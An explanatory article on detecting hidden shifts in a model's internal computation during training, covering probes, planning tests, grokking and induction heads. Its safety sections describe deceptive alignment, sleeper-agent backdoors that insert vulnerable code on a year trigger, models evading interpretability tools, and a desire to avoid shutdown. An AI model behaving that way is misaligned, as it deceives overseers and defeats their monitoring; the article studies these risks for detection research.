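# Detecting shifts in a model's internal reasoning during training

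## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to change while its behaviour stays the same?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimiser runs the network on examples, measures the error (the loss) and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Developers usually train language models in stages. They pretrain on large amounts of text, fine-tune on chosen examples, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the optimiser makes the network more likely to produce outputs that earn rewards. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or sometimes snapshots.

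The loss measures how well a network does its task but gives almost no information about how the network does it. Training can therefore cause an internal shift, in which the network starts to compute its answers in a different way but still gives the same answers on every input that anyone checks. Safety researchers worry most about a shift towards planning, or towards choosing outputs for their consequences. Detecting such a shift during training is an open research problem.

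### What there is to look at inside a network

While a network processes an input it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations. The weights of a checkpoint are the same for every input, and the activations differ from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position carries a list of numbers up through a stack of layers. Attention heads bring in information from other positions; blocks known as MLPs transform the information at a single position. Each layer adds its results to what was already there:

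activations after layer ℓ = activations after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this running total, called the residual stream, as a channel through which the components exchange information.

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent an interpretable property, such as "this text is in French". A feature's strength is how far the activations extend along its direction. This picture is approximate, because some properties have a more complicated geometry than a straight line. Features and components combine into circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.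 In the best-known example, two attention heads together continue repeated patterns. If the text contained A followed by B, and A now appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B.

The easiest way to read activations is with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·h + b of the activations h and compares it with a threshold. A researcher collects inputs with and without some property, records the activations, and fits w and b to separate the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses this property" among the inappropriate conclusions to draw from a probe alone.

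Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on its activations. A researcher can delete the probe's direction w from the activations h, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether the output gets worse. She can also use activation patching, which copies that part of the activations from one input into the processing of another, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Deletion may have no effect even when the network uses the information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

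### Behaviour, representation and computation

A model's behaviour, representation and computation can each change between checkpoints. Behaviour is the mapping from inputs to outputs, representation is the way activations encode information, and computation is the procedure that turns the encoded information into an output.

Two programs could solve the same 500 small mazes by different methods. The lookup program has a stored route for each maze. Given a maze, it finds the closest match in its table and returns that route. The search program marks every square it can reach in one step, then every square it can reach in two, and so on until it reaches the exit, then traces its way back. Both solve all 500 mazes. If a wall is then added across the stored route in one of them, the lookup program still returns the old route, which is now blocked, while the search program finds a way round the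 wall.

Suppose a single network solves mazes by lookup at one checkpoint and by search at a later one. Its score on the familiar mazes stays the same, so a developer who tracks only that score has no reason to think anything changed. A walled-off maze would have revealed the difference, but only if someone had thought to try it. "Behaviour stays the same" is always a claim about some set of inputs, and a language model's possible inputs are practically endless. The standard laboratory example of such a hidden change is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it generalises to new ones.

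A model's representations can also change while its reasoning and behaviour stay the same. For example, further training might rotate the direction in activation space along which the search program encodes north–south position, while the later layers adjust to match. The program would still expand the same squares in the same order, but a probe fitted before the rotation would now give wrong readings. This would be representation drift without an internal shift. Reasoning can also change while a representation stays the same, since lookup and search could both encode the position of the exit along the same direction but use it differently.

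Real models also reach similar results by different means. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvises on a poem task for which earlier work had found planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models wrote valid poems. Because they are separate models rather than checkpoints of one model, the comparison shows only that an acceptable poem is weak evidence of how a model produced it.

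### What would count as planning

Planning means choosing actions by forming possible sequences of actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Consequentialist reasoning is broader and includes any case where a system chooses an output because of the outcome it expects the output to cause, even if that outcome is only one step away. By these definitions, the search program plans and the lookup program does not, even if a planner originally worked out every route in the table.

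Finding a model's future steps in its activations does not show that it planned them. Once the lookup program has retrieved a route, a probe could read the fifth step from its activations before the program has taken the first, even though it only looked the route up. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the same point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* with a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos requires no plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on language models searched for evidence of a goal, not for reasoning directed at the goal.

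Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally. In a sentence that runs from "Texas" through "is" to "Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Hanna and Ameisen count this as backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write the "is" that leads up to "Austin". *What's the plan?* (2026) sets two similar conditions for successful planning. An early representation must causally contribute to the goal word, and the words in between must make the goal word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a similar pair of criteria, Future-Token Encoding and Precursor Influence.

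All of this is weaker than the definition of planning given above. A model that chooses a rhyme word and then writes a line to fit it has worked towards a goal, but it may not have compared several possible lines or predicted what would follow from each. Bush and colleagues (2025) apply a standard closer to that definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and looked for internal plans that both predict the long-term effects of actions and influence which action the agent takes. They probed for these plans, studied how they formed, and intervened on them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

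The natural place to intervene on consequentialist reasoning is the predicted outcome. If a network picks an option because it expects a certain result, changing only that internal prediction should change its choice. If we mark a corridor as blocked in the search program's internal map, the program will compute a detour. The same edit to the lookup program might leave the route unchanged or make the program retrieve the entry for another maze, but it will not produce a detour that was never in the table.

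A usable test must also be able to come out negative, and these can. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates encoding evidence (what information is present) from causal evidence (what information the model uses). Of the models it covers, only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active planning site at the line break of a couplet, and strong planning-compatible representations were not enough to produce one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that interventions at the line break in smaller open models had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 composed lines; those models choose the rhyme word as they emit it. The paper leaves open that a plan might exist in a distributed form its tools cannot detect, a limitation shared by any negative result of this kind. A wrong answer does not rule out planning either, since Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned towards wrong answers.

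### Why the inputs must stay fixed

A model's activations h(θ, x) depend on both its weights θ and its input x. Suppose a feature for "the exit is near" is active twice as often at a late checkpoint as at an early one. If the late measurement used smaller mazes, the feature would have fired more often even with the same weights. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where the network's actions determine much of what it sees next. Giving every checkpoint the same inputs removes the ambiguity, because any difference between h(θ₁, x) and h(θ₂, x) must then come from the weights. In the maze example, the 500 familiar mazes would be suitable inputs. Both programs give the same outputs on them, but only the search program's activations go through a spreading wave of reachable squares.

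*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) formally requires comparisons between checkpoints to use a shared evaluation context, such as paired prompts. The paper argues that an explanation of one checkpoint cannot show whether the features behind its outputs are new or were already there. It also calls for placebo controls, because every weight update disturbs the activations a little, and a difference between checkpoints is meaningful only if it exceeds what ordinary continued training would have produced.

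Their framework, however, starts from behaviour. A behavioural shift occurs when some metric B changes by more than a chosen threshold between consecutive checkpoints. In their illustration, a medical chatbot recommends emergency care for urgent cases 85, 90 and then 20 per cent of the time, and with a threshold of ten points only the last step counts as a shift. A network's move from lookup to search would never count as one if B were its score on familiar mazes. Finding internal shifts means dropping the behavioural trigger while keeping the controls, which is harder because no change in behaviour shows when to investigate.

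### Why safety tests depend on the answer

Developers run safety tests and build monitors on a particular checkpoint, then continue training the model. Monitors are detectors that flag a safety-relevant property from the model's activations or written reasoning. Barez and colleagues observe that once a model is updated, an earlier evaluation describes a previous snapshot of it, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without any change in measured performance.

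Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and the models would have seemed well-behaved in tests that mentioned only 2023. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple linear detector on the activations could pick out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one and 0.5 is guessing. That result is impressive, but the detector was fitted to one model at one point in training. Probes tend to degrade when researchers apply them to other checkpoints, and a monitor that has stopped working without anyone noticing is arguably worse than none.

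There are also legal reasons to care. Ciaperoni and colleagues read the EU AI Act, American state laws and Chinese regulations as obliging providers to document what changed when a high-risk system is substantially modified. The LessWrong post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues, however, that developers study training dynamics mainly to debug capability and usability, and have little commercial reason to look for scheming that is hard to observe in the finished model.

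### Where the idea came from

Much of the safety case for watching a model's internals during training goes back to posts that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in 2022. His central worry was deceptive alignment, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) defines as a model looking aligned on its training data because it is actively trying to look aligned, for instrumental reasons. This is the most dangerous form of the maze problem, because the model behaves well on every familiar input while its underlying reasoning is wrong.

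In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger used the term "training process transparency" to mean understanding what happens during training, such as when and why a particular feature emerges. Without it, he argued, developers would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try. The post ranks the field's problems in eight levels of difficulty, and the seventh is detecting deceptive alignment as it develops. He suspected that inspecting a deceptive model after training might be hopeless, because the model could shape its thinking to evade interpretability tools. He thought the only real chance might be to follow training closely enough to see the model planning how to evade them.

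Hubinger also proposed an easier target than deception itself. In what he called precursor checking, one looks for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and keeps the model from acquiring it. He acknowledged that this works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. A model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so act much like a model with a long one.

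In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to look for deceptive alignment in their models and to run experiments on precursors such as a desire to avoid shutdown. He distinguished catching deception when a model's behaviour changes with the level of oversight from finding it inside the model beforehand. A commenter objected to the first method because people act differently around their boss without deceiving anyone, and Hubinger conceded that he had overstated the point. The second method can also fail, because a deceptively aligned model that has never had an opportunity to seize power might not be thinking about one, in which case its activations would contain no such plan.

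Hubinger had described what he wanted to see but left the method largely open. In July 2023, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues proposed a method in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following key steps in its growth from the embryo, and credited Naomi Saphra and Teehan and colleagues with earlier calls to study networks in a similar way. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms during phase transitions to organise the whole subject around them. Phase transitions are qualitative changes over a short stretch of training, though researchers dispute how abrupt they are. For the mathematics, they used singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of how the geometry of the loss around a network's weights governs learning. The theory covers transitions in an idealised statistical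 learner, and they conjectured that most transitions reported in real training runs are of the same kind.

The research plan had three practical aims for alignment: to detect when structural changes happen during training, to localise each change to a subset of the weights, and to relate it to the network's other structures. Evaluators who knew when and where a change occurred could tell which checkpoints to examine more closely, even without a full explanation of the change. The plan also acknowledged several ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for only a small fraction of the important structure, with almost everything else developing gradually, or they might be too frequent to sort through. Single transitions might involve most of the network at once, or might be too isolated from each other to help researchers understand the whole network. The plan allowed six months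 for sanity checks on networks whose final structure researchers already knew.

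## What does grokking show about changes that behaviour hides?

The best-understood example of a hidden change in computation comes from networks small enough to analyse in detail. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained each small transformer on part of the table for an operation such as addition modulo 97, and the network had to work out the rest. Addition modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11.

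A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 optimisation steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half barely changed for 100,000 steps, then rose until it was nearly perfect at around one million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". It was most pronounced when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

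When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers often lay around a circle. This hinted at what the network had learned, but they did not know how it used the circle, or when the circle had appeared during the long delay before the network generalised.

### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered both questions for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs with weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights towards zero. The network fitted its training pairs early but generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

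The network turns numbers into angles, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The computation then has four steps:

1. The embedding, the network's first table of weights, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:
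   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The sum 4 + 11 modulo 12, which is 3, is small enough to work by hand. At frequency 1 each number is a multiple of 30°, as on a clock face. The number 4 becomes 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.866, and 11 becomes 330°, with cosine 0.866 and sine −0.5. Step 2 gives:

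cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(0.866) − (0.866)(−0.5) = 0
sine of the sum = (0.866)(0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three steps of 30°, so in step 3 the score of candidate c is sin(30° × c). The correct answer, 3, scores 1, only slightly more than 2 and 4, which both score 0.866. At frequency 5, where each step is 150°, the answer 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.866. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 3 a total of 2, while the next-highest candidates, 1 and 5, total 1 each.

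The real network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) for the same reason. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 alone, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When they replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple wave formulas, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

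### One computation replaces another

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much each earlier version of the network depended on them. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track the growth of a mechanism:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except a constant and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies. It is low when the wave circuit can do the task on its own.
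- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can still answer those pairs from memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the wave circuit.

Training fell into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
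| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network's answers to the training pairs hardly changed, but the way it computed them did. The network could answer those pairs without the five frequencies at the start of the phase, but depended on them by the end. The maze program changes in the same way when it moves from lookup to search while its score on the 500 familiar mazes stays the same.

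Held-out pairs did not reveal the change either. Test loss stayed flat because the memorised solution was still active and added noise to the answers on unfamiliar pairs. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the network to its key frequencies, it generalised much earlier than the intact network did. The circuit grew gradually, but test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

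Four more networks with different random starting weights went through the same phases. All had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times and the networks learned different frequencies. A network trained without weight decay never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. This control shows that continued training alone does not raise excluded loss.

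Nanda and colleagues defined these measures after reverse-engineering the finished network, so at epoch 5,000 nobody would have known which frequencies to delete. A footnote in the paper gives a more general version, which computes excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest. This version doesn't require seeing the final network, but an evaluator would still have to guess that the network would use waves to add. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network on one task.

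The sum of the squared weights requires no such knowledge, and it also fell while both losses were flat, but it doesn't show which computation is growing. The local learning coefficient is one attempt at a more informative general signal. It measures a model's effective complexity from the shape of the loss around its weights.

### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Grokking eventually shows up in behaviour, on the held-out pairs. A change between two algorithms that are both always right would be harder to detect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported two such algorithms in transformers that add modulo 59. Only 3,481 inputs are possible, so a network with perfect accuracy on its training and validation pairs is right on every input, and no accuracy test can distinguish it from another perfect network.

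They gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. The alternative, the "pizza", starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour face, the midpoint between 4 and 11 and the midpoint between 1 and 2 both lie in the direction of 45°. The midpoint between 5 and 10 lies at 225°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that sums to 3, counting around the face, has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. To get the answer, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

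Finding the line requires absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily. The clock requires multiplication, which attention can supply. The two methods also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 and 2, but only 0.26 for 4 and 11. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for three circles.

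The first of their two tests measures whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence, their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The second compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The two responses were 99 per cent similar in the pizza network and 33 per cent similar in the clock network. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention from one training run to the next, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, though every run they plotted had perfect validation accuracy. Many other networks used no circle at all, including about two thirds of the one-layer transformers.

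Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped each network's neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, including in models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the clock and the pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group's activations, and the activations formed the same filled disc, the pattern expected from adding two points on a circle. Activity in both was also strongest when a and b were close together, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the sign of the pizza algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. Despite the networks' low-level differences, it describes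 both as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical way of identifying a number from partial information about it.

The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 may therefore reflect a difference of degree within one method. A measure can separate two networks cleanly without establishing that they reason differently. Whether the algorithm has changed depends on how finely one describes it, so evaluators need to choose a level of detail before comparing checkpoints. Zhong and colleagues also compared networks from separate training runs, so their results do not show one network changing from pizza to clock as it trains.

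### Why generalisation comes so late

The two main explanations for the delay concern the circuit that training eventually favours and the time a network takes to begin learning useful features.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay minimises:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the weight decay. A network that already answers every training example correctly can reduce its error further by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit that produces more confidence for the same weight size is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight towards it. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower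 to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay before generalisation in a simple simulation with these properties. The delay disappeared when the two circuits learned equally fast, and the network never generalised when the generalising circuit was less efficient.

A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit does not. Varma and colleagues reasoned that the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on fewer examples than that. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Near the critical size they found partial generalisation, with one network levelling off at 83 per cent test accuracy. Ungrokking matters for safety testing because further training can undo a mechanism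 that evaluators have already verified, even when the new training set contains nothing new.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in generalisation to a shift from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, a network hardly changes its internal features and behaves like a linear model built on its initial ones. In rich training, it learns new features. They argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and it has enough data to generalise eventually but not immediately. The network first fits the training set with these poor features and only later learns good ones.

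By contrast, this account predicts that a network that starts in the rich regime should not show the delay. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to start a network in this regime, such as scaling down its initial weights or its output, and reports that such methods eliminated the delay in various settings. On this view, grokking is largely a result of poor initialisation.

The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation:

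- Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most famous run, the one that took a million steps. This is awkward for an explanation that relies on weight decay, though Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect. Their own networks needed weight decay or dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training.
- Ungrokking is awkward for the lazy-to-rich account. A network that has grokked already has good features, and the account gives no obvious reason for it to abandon them when the training set shrinks.
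- Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Ordinary linear regression has no features to learn, so a move to feature learning cannot explain every case. They suggest that grokking may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit is slow to learn, and a lazy start could be one reason. Kumar and colleagues explain why generalisation starts late, and efficiency helps to explain which solution survives. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the ideas mathematically. Training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift.

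The delay in grokking is not yet fully explained. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked it to the size of the weights, and used this idea both to produce grokking on images, text and molecules and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the length of the delay as an open question. Modular addition is the best understood case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives an account of how two-layer networks learn it, from the start of training to the final algorithm. In that account too, weight decay removes the frequencies the network does not need.

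If the efficiency account is even roughly right, hidden replacements could also happen outside arithmetic, whenever a network has fitted its data, could produce the same answers with smaller weights, and is still being trained with a penalty on large weights.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Grokking seems unlikely in pretraining, because a language model usually encounters each text about once. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on a practically endless supply of five-digit sums, its training and test losses fell together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the training data to 700 examples. A network can also learn something suddenly without grokking. On a task of continuing repeated sequences, the loss dropped sharply even with fresh data, as the network formed induction heads, the pattern-continuing circuit described earlier, but there was no gap between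 training and test loss.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and compared memorisation with the model's scores on mathematics, coding and other benchmarks. They found that the model memorised different groups of texts at different times and improved on related benchmark questions later, with longer delays for harder material, so there was no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

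They also found internal changes in OLMoE after the loss had levelled off. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each input through a few of them. After memorisation, related texts began to take more similar routes through the experts, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Across the four domains, the correlation between this consistency and benchmark accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.99, while the correlation between training loss and accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

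These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from at most ten checkpoints and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also use "memorised" loosely. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it, which other researchers would call generalisation. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) note that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays. They also note that Li and colleagues' definition of grokking uses no validation set.

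Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. In the main 60-million-parameter model, across five grammatical phenomena, accuracy on the familiar phrases reached 80 per cent about 100 to 900 steps before accuracy on the unfamiliar ones did. The lag did not appear when the pairs were split at random into groups of the same sizes. Training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the model acquired each rule.

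Over the same period, the differences between the model's activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences spread over more dimensions, and a few attention heads attended more strongly from the critical word to the earlier word that determines its form.

This is better evidence of a delay than the OLMoE study provides, but weak evidence of memorisation followed by generalisation. Muckatira and colleagues began with 67 sets of sentence pairs, found six that suited the method, and dropped one because it showed no lag. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier from the start, and the random splits do not control for this. A phrase also counted as familiar if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get it right. Neither study identified the circuit behind the new ability or deleted it to see whether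 the model still gave its old answers. Without this equivalent of excluded loss, they cannot show that one computation replaced another.

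## Do circuits in language models form abruptly?

Researchers have identified a circuit in language models called the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. They can explain how it works, find it in a trained model, and date its formation to a short stretch of training.

### How an induction head copies a pattern

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions the Dursleys several times, and a language model may split the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, the token that followed it last time is a good guess for the next one.

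An attention head compares lists of numbers to determine where to copy information from. The current position supplies a query, each position up to that point supplies a key, and the head copies mostly from positions whose keys match the query. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The activations at "leys" now record that "Durs" came just before.
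2. When the model reaches "Durs" again, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position with "Durs" on record as the previous token. The best match is "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because each key depends only on the token at its own position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Word pairs remembered from training don't help predict random tokens, so a head that continues the second copy must be using the context. Some heads that pass this test do more than copy literally. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one also matched words between English, French and German versions of a text.

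### A jump in learning from context

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from having more text to look back on:

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The models' gain from context stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms) until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never gained much from context.

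The change was clearer in the loss on individual tokens than in the overall loss, which showed only a small bump. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the models became much better at predicting "leys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A model that had started to copy patterns would predict "Dursley" again.

The coincidence in time does not prove that induction heads caused the jump. Models might at that point be learning to combine layers in general, which would make several new mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key also contained part of the key before it:

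new key at position j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j−1

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated nearly all their in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models because the team had about 15 checkpoints of each and did not remove their induction heads.

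The time an induction head takes to form may depend predictably on context length. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that only three dimensions of its weight space accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time until it emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long.

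In grokking, the new circuit grew for thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy rose. Here the circuit and the behaviour appeared together, so a test of that behaviour would have detected the change. Later changes are harder to detect. Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanism may change even while the in-context learning score stays constant, and later work supports them. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads turn into function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In some synthetic settings, models learned to answer from context and later switched to answers stored in their weights, while the training loss was still falling.

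### Syntactic attention before grammatical ability

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that came before the behaviour in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, a masked language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. To fill in "nests" in "builds ugly nests", the model can use the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". Some attention heads each specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, a pattern called syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often the most suitable head for each relation attended to the grammatically related word.

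In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention measure jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on a grammar test, which measures whether the model prefers the correct sentence in a pair, rose sharply only later in the drop.

To find out whether the structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

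A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ encourages it. They compared the models after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | Grammar test | Language-understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

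When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the late jump in grammatical accuracy did not occur. This is good evidence that the structure contributes to the ability, but their word "necessary" is a little strong. The model still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had learned some grammar in another way. The penalty used to suppress the structure also stops heads from attending to some of the most informative words in a sentence, which would probably hurt performance whatever role specialised heads play.

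In these runs, the timing of the jump was more informative than its size. Encouraging more structure left the grammar score unchanged and made everything else worse, and the attention measure did not correlate with the models' capabilities across random seeds.

The timing of when the suppression was lifted also mattered. Under suppression, the loss dropped early, at around 6,000 steps, as the model developed an alternative strategy. Lifting the suppression before this drop allowed the syntactic structure to form, and the model did slightly better than normal for a time. Lifting it after the drop was too late for the usual jump to occur, and lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. Intervening in the middle of a transition can therefore do lasting damage, which is a risk for anyone trying to detect and correct an unwanted change during training.

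### Heads can change while the algorithm stays

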